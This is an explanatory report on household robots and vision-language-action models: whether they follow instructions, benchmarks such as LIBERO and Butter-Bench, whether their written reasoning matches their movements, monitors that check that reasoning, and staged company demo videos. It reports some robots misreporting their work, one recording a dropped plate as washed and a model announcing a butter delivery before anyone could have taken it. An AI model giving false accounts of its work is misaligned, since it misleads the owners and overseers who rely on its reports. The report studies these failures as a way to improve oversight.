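Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested, even though some of the new wordings were bizarre, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. The models either understood language very well or made little use of it. Fei and colleagues then deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped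 almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the soup.

### Scenes that give the task away

In most of LIBERO, each scene belongs to one task, so during training a model can predict the right movement from the picture alone. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen with the same objects, and only the instructions distinguish them. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% on the Object suite but only 10.0% on Goal, which is what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. π0.5 fell to 10.2% on Goal and to 51.7% on average over the four suites.

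*LangForce* (2026) reports that instructions also made only a small difference for a simulated humanoid. A model that learned tabletop tasks without ever receiving an instruction succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions.

Fei and colleagues went too far in concluding that almost all models ignore language. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests with different results. In Xie and Alanwar's test, OpenVLA-OFT carried out a swapped instruction in 97% of attempts in the Goal kitchen. Jiang and colleagues swapped the named object in the Object suite and found that four other models headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. VLAs can evidently learn to use words if the training data makes the words necessary.

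A home is like the Goal kitchen because people ask for many different things in the same room. A policy trained on recordings of only one chore in each room would learn to ignore the request. Existing recordings are not much help either, because *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the VLA datasets it examined were unique.

### Other objects, empty commands and impossible requests

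Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which the scene is familiar and the instruction is feasible but unfamiliar. π0.5 did best of the three models in their main comparison, but it touched the named object in only 30.8% of attempts and completed the task in 13.2%. In 60.9% it completed the old training task instead. In one suite, when the researchers removed the object used in the training task, average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%. This suggests that the familiar object had been diverting the arm from the one named in the instruction.

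A home robot could receive an empty instruction whenever its speech recognition misses a sentence. Jang and colleagues, at a South Korean research institute, ran six versions of five models 200 times each in the Goal kitchen with no instruction. The arm started moving every time. Five of the six versions completed one of the kitchen's tasks, in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Two versions of GR00T, Nvidia's VLA, chose their task according to the instruction, but when it named an action the robot could not perform, they still completed some other task in 61% to 73% of attempts.

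The likely cause is that every instruction in the training data matches what the robot then did, as in Figure's recordings for Helix. Some developers even cut out the moments when the robot stands still. *Leap-VLA* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that a mismatched instruction can make the robot grasp unrelated objects or knock things over. The problem can also arise partway through a task. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a condition the task depends on stops being true while the robot is working, and models often keep heading for the original target.

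A robot that reacts to a changed word in its instruction may still not have understood the word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged scenes so that colours and positions were no longer paired as they had been in training. The model GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position and 5% when it gave a colour. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the 5% suggests that the model was consistently following a wrong rule. It had linked "red" to moving the arm down, wherever the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also describes instructions triggering a familiar movement regardless of what the camera shows.

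Newer models have improved mostly on the easier test. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, and the model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 83.9% on its reworded instructions. On LIBERO-PRO, however, the model that *Leap-VLA* introduces scored 85.7% with reworded instructions and 20.4% when the task itself changed. An earlier model, X-VLA, scored 96.8% and 6.8% on the same two tests, so the rewording scores alone would make it look better at understanding language.

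Getting a robot to do a task in a particular way is even harder than getting it to choose the requested object. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that models may do the right task while ignoring directions about how to do it. A robot recording normally has one instruction for its whole length, so the words may serve only as a label for the task. In that case, the robot would treat "carry the soup slowly" the same as "carry the soup".

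### Repairs

Fang and colleagues found a way to strengthen the effect of the words without retraining the VLA. At each step they predict the movement twice, once with the instruction and once from the images alone, and exaggerate the difference:

movement = a(images) + ω · [a(images, words) − a(images)]

When ω (omega) is 1, this gives the ordinary movement. Suppose the hand would move 6 cm left, towards the usual cup, based on the images alone, but only 1 cm left with the instruction included. The instruction has shifted the movement 5 cm to the right. Setting ω to 2 doubles that shift, so the hand moves 4 cm to the right, towards the cup the owner named. If the instruction doesn't change the predicted movement, raising ω has no effect.

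In simulation, the better version of this method raised π0.5's grounding from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success from 13.2% to 21.7%, so the simulated robot still failed almost four times in five. On real robots, grounding improved by an average of 9.4% and success by 17.2%.

Jang and colleagues tried to keep robots still when they had no proper instruction. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the prompt stopped none of the six models. They had more success with a check that compares the first predicted movement with the one predicted for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. This worked on empty and meaningless instructions for five of the six models. They also retrained GR00T with examples of standing still. It then completed no tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, though the arm sometimes drifted. It still started moving in response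 to impossible requests.

Another option is to rewrite the request before it reaches the policy. For π0 and π0.5, *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that the best wording for each task nearly closed a 21-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A vision-language model that rewrote requests using learned rules raised success by 16% to 27% relative to the original wording. This could turn "stick the mug in the washer" into a phrase the policy can follow, but it would not help a policy that goes to the same mug regardless of the request.

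### Butter-Bench: an errand without arms

Robots increasingly rely on general language models to interpret requests. For example, Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model's part on its own. The researchers, from the company Andon Labs, removed nearly all the difficulty of movement by using a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The language model chose one action at a time, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

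The errand was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each of six models attempted the whole errand five times and each of five parts of it five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
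| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved and ask where | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Whole errand | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

No model ever both noticed that the user had gone and asked where to find them. Grok 4 announced a delivery and was back on its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. These are failures of understanding in the ordinary sense, because "bring me the butter" implies that the person should end up with it.

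The ranking of the models means less, because Gemini's 40% is 12 successes in 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1, in second place, had 11. Some scores are also misleading. Claude correctly suspected which bag held the butter but got lost while trying to look more closely, so the run counted as a failure. The researchers judged that its 60% on route planning was mostly luck.

Those models date from 2025. In the closest newer comparison, *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on several robot bodies for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. The models still had trouble keeping track of where they were and remembering a layout. None of the tasks involved a person who might have wandered off, so the results don't show whether newer models would handle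 Butter-Bench's missing user any better.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, written for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra chose and handled objects from camera images on a real two-armed robot with 90% success on the harder of two tests. Conventional control software had a 30% success rate on the same test. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5. When Astra had to pick ready-made movements from text descriptions, its success rate was only 25% on the simpler test. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that current Claude models nearly always responded well to everyday situations described in text, but often misread the same situations when controlling a simulated robot.

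### Asking which cup

Some instructions are ambiguous. If there are two cups on the table, "bring me the cup" could mean either one, and the robot should ask which. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model proposes several possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the plausible ones, acts if only one remains, and asks if there are more.

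The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers. Suppose a developer collects nine requests and notes the probability that the planner gave to the correct action each time (the numbers are invented):

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The error score for each request is 1 minus this probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. To keep the correct action in the set at least 80% of the time, the developer takes the score at position

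k = (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8

counting from the smallest (and rounding up if k is not a whole number). The eighth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Now the owner says "bring me the cup". The planner gives 0.48 to the blue cup, 0.37 to the white cup, 0.10 to a glass and 0.05 to anything else. Both cups pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one. If the owner says "the blue cup" and its probability rises to 0.88, only that action remains and the robot fetches it. A stricter target needs more practice cases, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With only nine, no cut-off could be set, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

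The set is guaranteed to contain the correct action for at least 80% of new requests on average, provided that new requests come from the same mix as the practice ones and that the correct action is among those the planner proposed. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot can then carry the cup without dropping it, or apply to each speaker separately. If adults make 80% of the requests and children make the rest, the method could work for 95% of the adults' requests but only 20% of the children's and still reach 80% overall.

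KnowNo also needs a planner that lists its options. A VLA that goes directly from words to movement produces no such list, and an unclear request may lead to behaviour with no clear aim. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes π0.5 moving the arm at random after the command "Put the apple away", which does not specify where the apple should go.

Later work has looked at what the robot should ask. For *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), an annotator sorted the failures of two VLAs by cause. In about half of the instructions that failed at least once, the model had misunderstood a phrase such as "the middle bowl", for example by choosing the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. In those cases, the robot could usefully ask which bowl the person means. For other failures, it would need to ask for a distance or a plan. But being able to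 ask is not enough, because the robot must first suspect a misunderstanding. The models in Butter-Bench could have messaged the missing user at any time.

The instructions in these experiments are also easier to understand than a family's speech at home. The LIBERO tests feed typed text to the model, and the user in Butter-Bench wrote on Slack. Jang and colleagues mention failed speech recognition and overheard conversation as everyday sources of bad instructions, but they also supplied those instructions as text. A strong accent, a child's unfinished sentence or a running tap can alter a request before the planner receives it. KnowNo's guarantee would then no longer apply if the practice requests had been clean text. To restore it, a developer would have to collect practice requests through the robot's own microphone, from the people who will use it and with the usual household noise.

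## Whether a robot's explanation matches what it did

In March 2024 Figure released a video of its humanoid Figure 01 running a model from OpenAI. A man asks the robot for something to eat, and it hands him an apple. When he asks why, the robot says the apple was the only food on the table it could offer. According to Figure, OpenAI's models handled vision and language, while Figure's own neural networks produced the fast arm and hand movements, so the explanation did not come from the networks that moved the arm.

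The robot's reason for handing over the apple may well have been correct. But anyone who could see the table could have given it, and so could a language model with no information about what happened inside the networks that moved the arm. If those networks had only learned to pick up anything round and red, the robot would still have handed over the apple, and its explanation would have sounded just as sensible. To find out whether it mattered that the apple was food, someone would have to replace it with a red ball and repeat the request.

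If the OpenAI model also chose which action to start, its answer could be about its own choice. But a language model asked about an earlier choice writes a new sentence, and that sentence may not match the calculation that produced the choice.

### Where the words come from

In the apple video, the explanation came after the movement. Other robots write a plan first, as π0.5 does with its subtasks, so an owner could compare the words with what the arm does next. Some VLAs write a longer passage about the scene, the next step and which way the hand should move, then use it as an input when calculating the movement. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, after the practice of having language models work through a problem in writing before answering.

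Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, call this arrangement "think-then-act" and write it as

p(reasoning and movement | images, request) = p(reasoning | images, request) × p(movement | reasoning, images, request)

The last term includes the reasoning, so the text can affect the movement. It also includes the images and the request, so the network may learn to get everything it needs from those and ignore the text. Reversing the order, which Lin and colleagues call "decide-then-explain", gives

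p(movement and explanation | images, request) = p(movement | images, request) × p(explanation | movement, images, request)

Here the explanation has no influence on the movement, however convincing it sounds.

### Why a higher success rate does not settle it

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early robot policy that reasons in writing. The model restates the task, lists the steps, picks the current one and gives a direction such as "move left". It then writes down where the gripper and the objects are in the camera image before it outputs a movement. The researchers ran 314 trials per model on a real robot arm. With a familiar camera view, the reasoning model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for the same kind of VLA trained on the same robot data without reasoning. With an unfamiliar view, the rates were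 64% and 30%, so the average gain was 28 points. A version that reasoned only about the steps, without positions or directions, succeeded in 48% of trials with each view.

Software, rather than people, wrote the reasoning that this model learned from, adding it to 2.5 million recorded moments in seven days. Google's Gemini model received the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements the robot had made, and produced a plan and a brief reason for each movement. The reasons in the training examples were therefore guesses that Gemini generated after the fact about why a human operator had steered the arm that way.

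*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report, gives examples of its VLA's written reasoning as a robot packs a bag. The text first gives the next step as picking up a yellow tennis ball, with the left arm moving forward, and later as putting the ball in the white bag. Real robots made more progress in multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, with the reasoning switched on. The report also recommends using the text to predict what the robot will do next, but supports this with examples rather than a measurement.

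These gains show that the reasoning is useful, but not that it reflects how the robot chose its movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call useful reasoning "functional" and reasoning that reflects how the movement was chosen "faithful". On 200 scenes, they compared versions of a driving model with and without extra training by trial and error. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to a human driver's, even where an annotator found that the written reasoning had not improved or had got worse.

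Robots can also benefit from reasoning that they never write. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that policies trained on reasoning text could keep their improved performance when they skipped the text during use. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly attributes the benefit to what the network learns from the text rather than to the text it outputs. In a simulated test by Lin and colleagues, a robot arm succeeded in 62.0% of attempts without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it moved first and explained afterwards. The best result came from the arrangement in which the explanation could not have caused the movement. (The two reasoning versions also differed in their training, so the order in use may not be the whole cause.)

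Generating the text also slows the robot, which gives developers another reason to drop it. Zawalski and colleagues' reasoning model generates about 350 symbols for each movement, compared with seven for the ordinary VLA. *TacitVLA* (2026) reports that such policies choose a movement 0.3 to 0.5 times a second, compared with three to four times for the same design without reasoning. It lists several models that developers have run without generating the text, including π0.5. Others replace the words with numbers inside the network, much like the vector in Helix. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which mixes written and visual reasoning, lets the robot skip parts of the chain. A home robot could easily work this way and still use a separate language model to give reasons when asked, and its owner could not tell from the voice.

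### Changing the text and watching the arm

Researchers can test faithfulness by altering only the reasoning text and recording whether the movement changes. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short passage before every ten movements. They used LIBERO's Goal kitchen, where the scene alone doesn't give the robot enough information to succeed. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task.

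| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model as usual | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Taken from a run with the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and starting positions. Supplying the right reasoning raised success by 47.8 points and helped in all ten tasks, so the text clearly influenced the arm, though it was far from the only influence. The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short.

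The second row matters more to someone who supervises the robot by reading its reasoning. When the reasoning named the wrong object, the arm still completed the correct task in about three attempts out of four. But most of the substitute names were for objects that weren't in the kitchen, so the arm often had no wrong object to go to. Swapping the names of two cups on the same table might have misled it more often.

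In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between reasoning and action in the same model. Across 100 simulated attempts, it succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. Differences this small could be chance. The edits changed what the gripper did in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but gibberish changed it about as often as meaningful text, and the changes did not follow the action described.

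The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Trinh and colleagues also swapped object names in LIBERO's other three suites, where the scene reveals more of the task, and success fell by only 3 to 6 points. The text seems to affect this model's actions mainly when the picture leaves the task unclear, as it often would in a home.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text the model generated about its gripper with what the simulated fingers did next. When the text described an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved less than two millimetres. Many of those cases may not be mismatches, because the model can generate "grasp the bowl" while the robot's hand is still on the way there. The mismatch was clearer when the text was about releasing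 an object, after which the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

Training affects how much the reasoning text matters. In *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), Yin, Lin and colleagues first taught a model to copy examples of reasoning. When they changed how the simulated robot's joints behaved, the model's success fell by 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model that had never learned to reason. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward for completing the task, the loss shrank to 24.4 points. Hiding the reasoning text increased the loss to 27.7 points, so the text accounted for less than half of the improvement. The reward depended on finishing the task and using the right format, so the model could earn it even if its reasoning text was untrue.

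Other models depend on their reasoning much more. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave a policy called GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. In tests on a driving model, Lin and colleagues replaced its reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene. Its score for choosing a direction dropped from 72.14% to 11.84%, but its average error in plotting a path grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The reasoning strongly affected the direction, which the model expressed as a command, but had little effect on the shape of the path. Household chores require both kinds of output, so a robot's explanation might accurately reflect how it chose a cup but not how it picked it up.

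Steering the reasoning text can also improve a car's driving. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA, away from likely mistakes as the model generated it. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the share that ended in a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method made the robot arm's reasoning more accurate but barely changed its success rate.

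### Matching words and hidden causes

An arm can also fail to carry out a good plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that writes that it needs to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. After training on the smallest of their datasets, the researchers' policy wrote plans that were 100% correct on familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from the movement. The researchers had the policy propose ten sequences of movements, simulated the outcome of each, and used GPT-4o to find one whose final picture matched the plan. This raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks.

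This check makes the plan a cause of the movement, because the plan determines which proposal the robot carries out. But Wu and colleagues could simulate the outcomes with the same software that served as the test world. A home robot would need another way to predict what will happen when it reaches into a crowded cupboard, such as a learned model of the world, and errors in that prediction could lead the robot to choose the wrong movement.

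Without such a mechanism, a match between a robot's explanation and its movement is little evidence that the explanation caused the movement. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lane and explains that a fallen tree blocks the road. If the car still changes lane after someone edits the tree out of the picture, the tree was not the reason. Similarly, if a home robot takes a blue cup "because it is dirty", a tester could wash the cup, put it back in the same place and repeat the request. If the robot takes the blue cup again, it may be choosing the cup for its colour or position.

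A stricter test is to plant a cause for the behaviour and check whether the explanation mentions it. The best-known example used text-only language models, so it shows what could happen in a robot but not how often. In a 2023 study that Wu and colleagues cite as a precedent, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models began to favour A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and cited the content of the question instead. Robots also learn hidden associations, like the model in the previous section that had linked "red" to moving the arm down. If that robot had said it reached for a cup because the cup was red, the explanation would have been false even when it got the right cup.

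### Helping people correct the robot

An inaccurate explanation may still help someone diagnose a failure. When the robot built by Zawalski and colleagues failed to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. An engineer could then work on object recognition instead of the grip. The researchers warned that reading the text is not "bullet-proof", because the robot can write one plan and carry out another. In their experience, the two usually matched.

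The researchers also tested corrections in ordinary language on their hardest tasks, where the robot succeeded in 32% of attempts on its own. An operator could interrupt each attempt once, with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot kept the new version for five steps. Success rose to 80%. Models without written reasoning improved less with the same kind of help.

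The experiment shows that people can correct a robot effectively through its written reasoning. It doesn't show that reading the text helped the operator notice the mistake, since watching the arm head for the hammer might have been enough. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who can read the reasoning with people who can only watch, and preferably neither group would have worked with robots before.

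### Trusting the robot too much

A plausible reason could also persuade someone to leave a robot alone when they should stop it. The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), tested guidance rather than explanations. Participants first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task, where they could see how well it worked. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the participants had to decide whether to follow the robot. One of the researchers told CBS News that all of them did, however badly it had performed earlier.

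Participants stopped following the robot only if it made mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some continued. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers considered explanations other than trust. The participants, many of them students, may have realised that there was no real fire, wanted to be polite or thought that the experiment required them to follow. CBS News adds that people were less inclined to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, which are closer to everyday use at home.

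Later work suggests that conversation could add to the problem. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites findings that politeness, speech and human-like faces increase people's trust in robots, and that people tend to trust automated systems they have no experience with. Figure 01's answer about the apple was polite, spoken and reasonable, so it would probably increase trust too. But those findings predate robots that talk using large language models, and they don't show whether a fluent excuse would preserve people's trust in a robot that keeps breaking cups. An experiment could show three groups the same failures, with a robot that stays silent, one that gives the true cause or one that gives an invented cause, and measure how quickly each group steps in.

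### Catching a wrong plan before the arm moves

The best argument for imperfect explanations is that some come early enough for the owner to intervene. If the robot says, "I'll put the painted mug in the dishwasher", the owner can say no while the mug is still on the table. This works even if the announcement leaves out much of what the network computes, as long as the robot usually does what it announced. An explanation given afterwards is too late to protect the mug, but it may reveal that the robot mistook it for an ordinary one.

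Reading the plan helps only with mistakes that appear in it. Suppose a robot attempts 100 chores, misunderstands ten of them and drops something in another ten (the numbers are invented). An owner who reads every plan could prevent up to ten failures, but not the drops, because the plans for those chores would look fine. In the familiar tasks where Wu and colleagues' policy produced only correct plans, reading them would not have prevented any failures.

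The owner also needs time to react. Gemini Robotics 1.5 works at several levels of detail, from whole steps such as packing a rain jacket down to small motions such as "move the gripper to the left". Nobody could approve every small motion, but a robot could announce each whole step and wait for an answer before doing anything hard to undo.

Software could do some of the reading. The model that Karnik and colleagues used to correct the arm's reasoning can also act as a monitor, comparing the text with the camera images and raising a warning if the text is likely to be wrong. On passages from the robot arm, it flagged 83.6% of those that another AI model had judged incorrect, and 13.4% of the correct ones. How useful the warnings are depends on how often incorrect text comes before an incorrect movement. If the text has little effect on how the gripper moves, the monitor would often stop the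 robot when it was about to do the right thing, and the owner might soon start ignoring the warnings.

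## What company demonstration videos show and leave out

The public saw Figure 01's answer about the apple in a company video, which is how people have seen most home humanoids. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that companies arrange nearly all complex robot demonstrations beforehand and run them by remote control, according to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026). On 18 November he gave the example that if a robot picks up an apple from a table and someone then moves the table, the robot may no longer be able to find the apple. Figure released another video with an apple that month in reply to Musk.

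Five days later Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted a 41-second clip, which 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes. A Figure 03 takes an apple from a table and puts it back. Someone moves the table and asks again, and the robot walks to the new spot and picks up the apple. Adcock called this fully autonomous and "zero-shot", meaning the robot had no training for that task.

The clip is fairly good evidence that the robot was not replaying a fixed sequence of movements, because its hand would then have closed on empty air unless the crew had rehearsed both positions of the table. It does not count against remote control, because a person looking through the robot's cameras would have found the apple at once. Five days is also long enough to practise, so only Adcock's word supports the claim that the task was "zero-shot". No one has independently tested any of Figure's home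 demonstrations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

### Who is moving the robot

A robot can perform a task autonomously, replay preprogrammed movements, or copy a remote operator. The NESS (2025) advises viewers to ask which of these they are watching, since all three can look the same on film. At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that most humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or limited to very specific paths and chores (*Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*).

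In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. A person's hand came into view at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's. Musk said in a separate post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, and that the set-up used a fixed table and a box holding only one shirt. Most companies disclose less, but anyone who saw only the video would have missed that post.

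Tesla was less open in October 2024, when Optimus robots mingled with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the robots walked using their own software, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their conversations and other interactions. Tesla did not advertise the operators, according to Fortune (2025), though guests could find out by asking. A voice from at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human".

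A year later, Musk wrote that the movements in a video of Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". That would rule out a remote operator, but a robot can use a neural network to keep its balance while following a routine that a person designed.

1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO on 28 October 2025, calling it the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot". Operators controlled NEO in large parts of the launch videos, and many viewers felt betrayed, according to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, an article in the robotics newsletter It Can Think.

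Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal had visited the company and filmed the same robot, NEO, for *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*. According to DroneXL's (2025) summary of the visit, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher, and it did nothing autonomously. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), Stern wrote that it also took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

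1X was open with Stern about the operator. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told her that people who bought a NEO for delivery in 2026 would have to accept operators seeing inside their homes. Eric Jang, also of 1X, wrote publicly that the product was early and that "There will be mistakes". The company was franker in these statements than in its launch film, and many people who saw the film probably never read the statements.

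Teleoperated footage is still useful evidence about the robot's body. If a person cannot fold a shirt through NEO's arms and cameras, better software may not solve the problem. NEO was slow during its five minutes at the dishwasher even though a human was making every decision, so the delay must have come from the hardware, the remote link or the operator's limited view. 1X trains its software on recordings of operators, who wear Quest 3 headsets according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Software that copies slow movements will probably be slow too, at least at first.

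### Chosen takes

According to Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, Figure released its Helix 02 kitchen video on 27 January 2026 and says that no operator controlled the robot. The robot empties a dishwasher, puts the dishes away in cabinets, reloads the machine and starts it. Figure describes a single four-minute run of 61 actions with no resets or human intervention. This account is unusually specific, but it leaves out how many times the company tried.

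If a robot succeeds in a proportion *p* of attempts and the company films *n* takes, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that succeeds 9% of the time, like the weaker one in Figure's later trial in 30 homes, would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.91²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 takes. A published clip of the successful take would look the same as one from a robot that never failed.

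The table applies this to a chore of 61 actions, assuming that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others and that the robot never recovers from a failure.

| Success rate per action | Chance of completing all 61 | Chance of at least one complete run in 20 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.4% | 59% |
| 97% | 16% | 97% |
| 99% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.83% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The second robot fails about five times out of six and the last only once in ten, a huge difference to an owner. But a company that filmed 20 takes would almost certainly get a perfect video from either robot, so the video would hardly help a viewer tell them apart. If the company instead announced a single take in advance and promised to publish it whatever happened, the last robot would be more than five times as likely to succeed as the second, and a success would be real evidence in the robot's favour.

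One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, even if it was the first and only attempt, because a robot that succeeds only once in 20 attempts may happen to do so the first time. A company could also film 20 takes of a four-minute chore in 80 minutes, plus the time to put the dishes back, and publish only the one that worked. Nothing in Figure's account suggests that it needed that many.

Real failures, however, tend to cluster. If most of a robot's errors happen in a few bad runs, for example when the plates are wet, it will complete more runs than the table shows. Clustering also affects how many takes a video needs. A success rate of 9% across many homes could mean that a robot nearly always succeeds in a few kitchens and never in the rest. The first take would then probably succeed in one of those few kitchens, while even 20 takes would all fail in any other.

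Recovering from errors changes the result even more. Suppose a robot gets 97% of its actions right the first time and corrects nine out of ten of its errors. Its effective success rate per action is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 99.7%, which raises its chance of completing all 61 actions from 16% to 83%. Figure mentions "implicit error recovery" in the kitchen run but doesn't say how many errors the robot made or how many it could have recovered from.

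A visible mistake can make a video more informative, because it shows how the robot responds. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, recalls in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine* that in late 2024 a laundry robot pulled two shirts out of the hamper at once. Levine assumed that the attempt was over, but the robot untangled the shirts, put one back and folded the other. An editor who wanted a smooth video might have cut this part, although it was the best evidence in the footage that the robot could recover from a mistake.

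### Cuts and playback speed

Editing makes a successful demonstration much easier to film. The robot in the first row of the table gets 95% of its actions right, so it would need about 23 attempts on average to complete all 61 actions in one uncut shot. If the company split the chore into six shots of about ten actions each, the robot would get through each shot about 60% of the time. The crew would then need about ten short takes in total, which is less filming than two full runs.

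Between shots, someone can also turn a cup so that its handle faces the robot, or put the robot back in position. Rivière and Denain, who assessed robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, found that many demonstrations seem to depend on frequent resets like these. The kitchen run did not depend on such resets if Figure's description is accurate.

A cut in a video can hide where a robot put things. Levine describes a test in which π0.5 had to put away kitchen utensils. The robot couldn't open the drawer, so it opened the oven instead and started putting the utensils inside. A video that cut from a cluttered counter to a clear one would make this look like a success. In another test, a robot dropped a plate on the floor, drove on so that its cameras no longer showed the plate, and recorded it as washed.

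Playback speed is easier to disclose, and some companies label it. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, according to Rivière and Denain. In a Skild AI video, a robot puts earbuds into their charging case, but the playback speed varies so much that the two analysts could estimate only that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. At five times normal speed, NEO's work at the dishwasher would last one minute and look fairly competent. Faster playback also shortens the pauses when a robot is stuck or an operator is deciding what to do.

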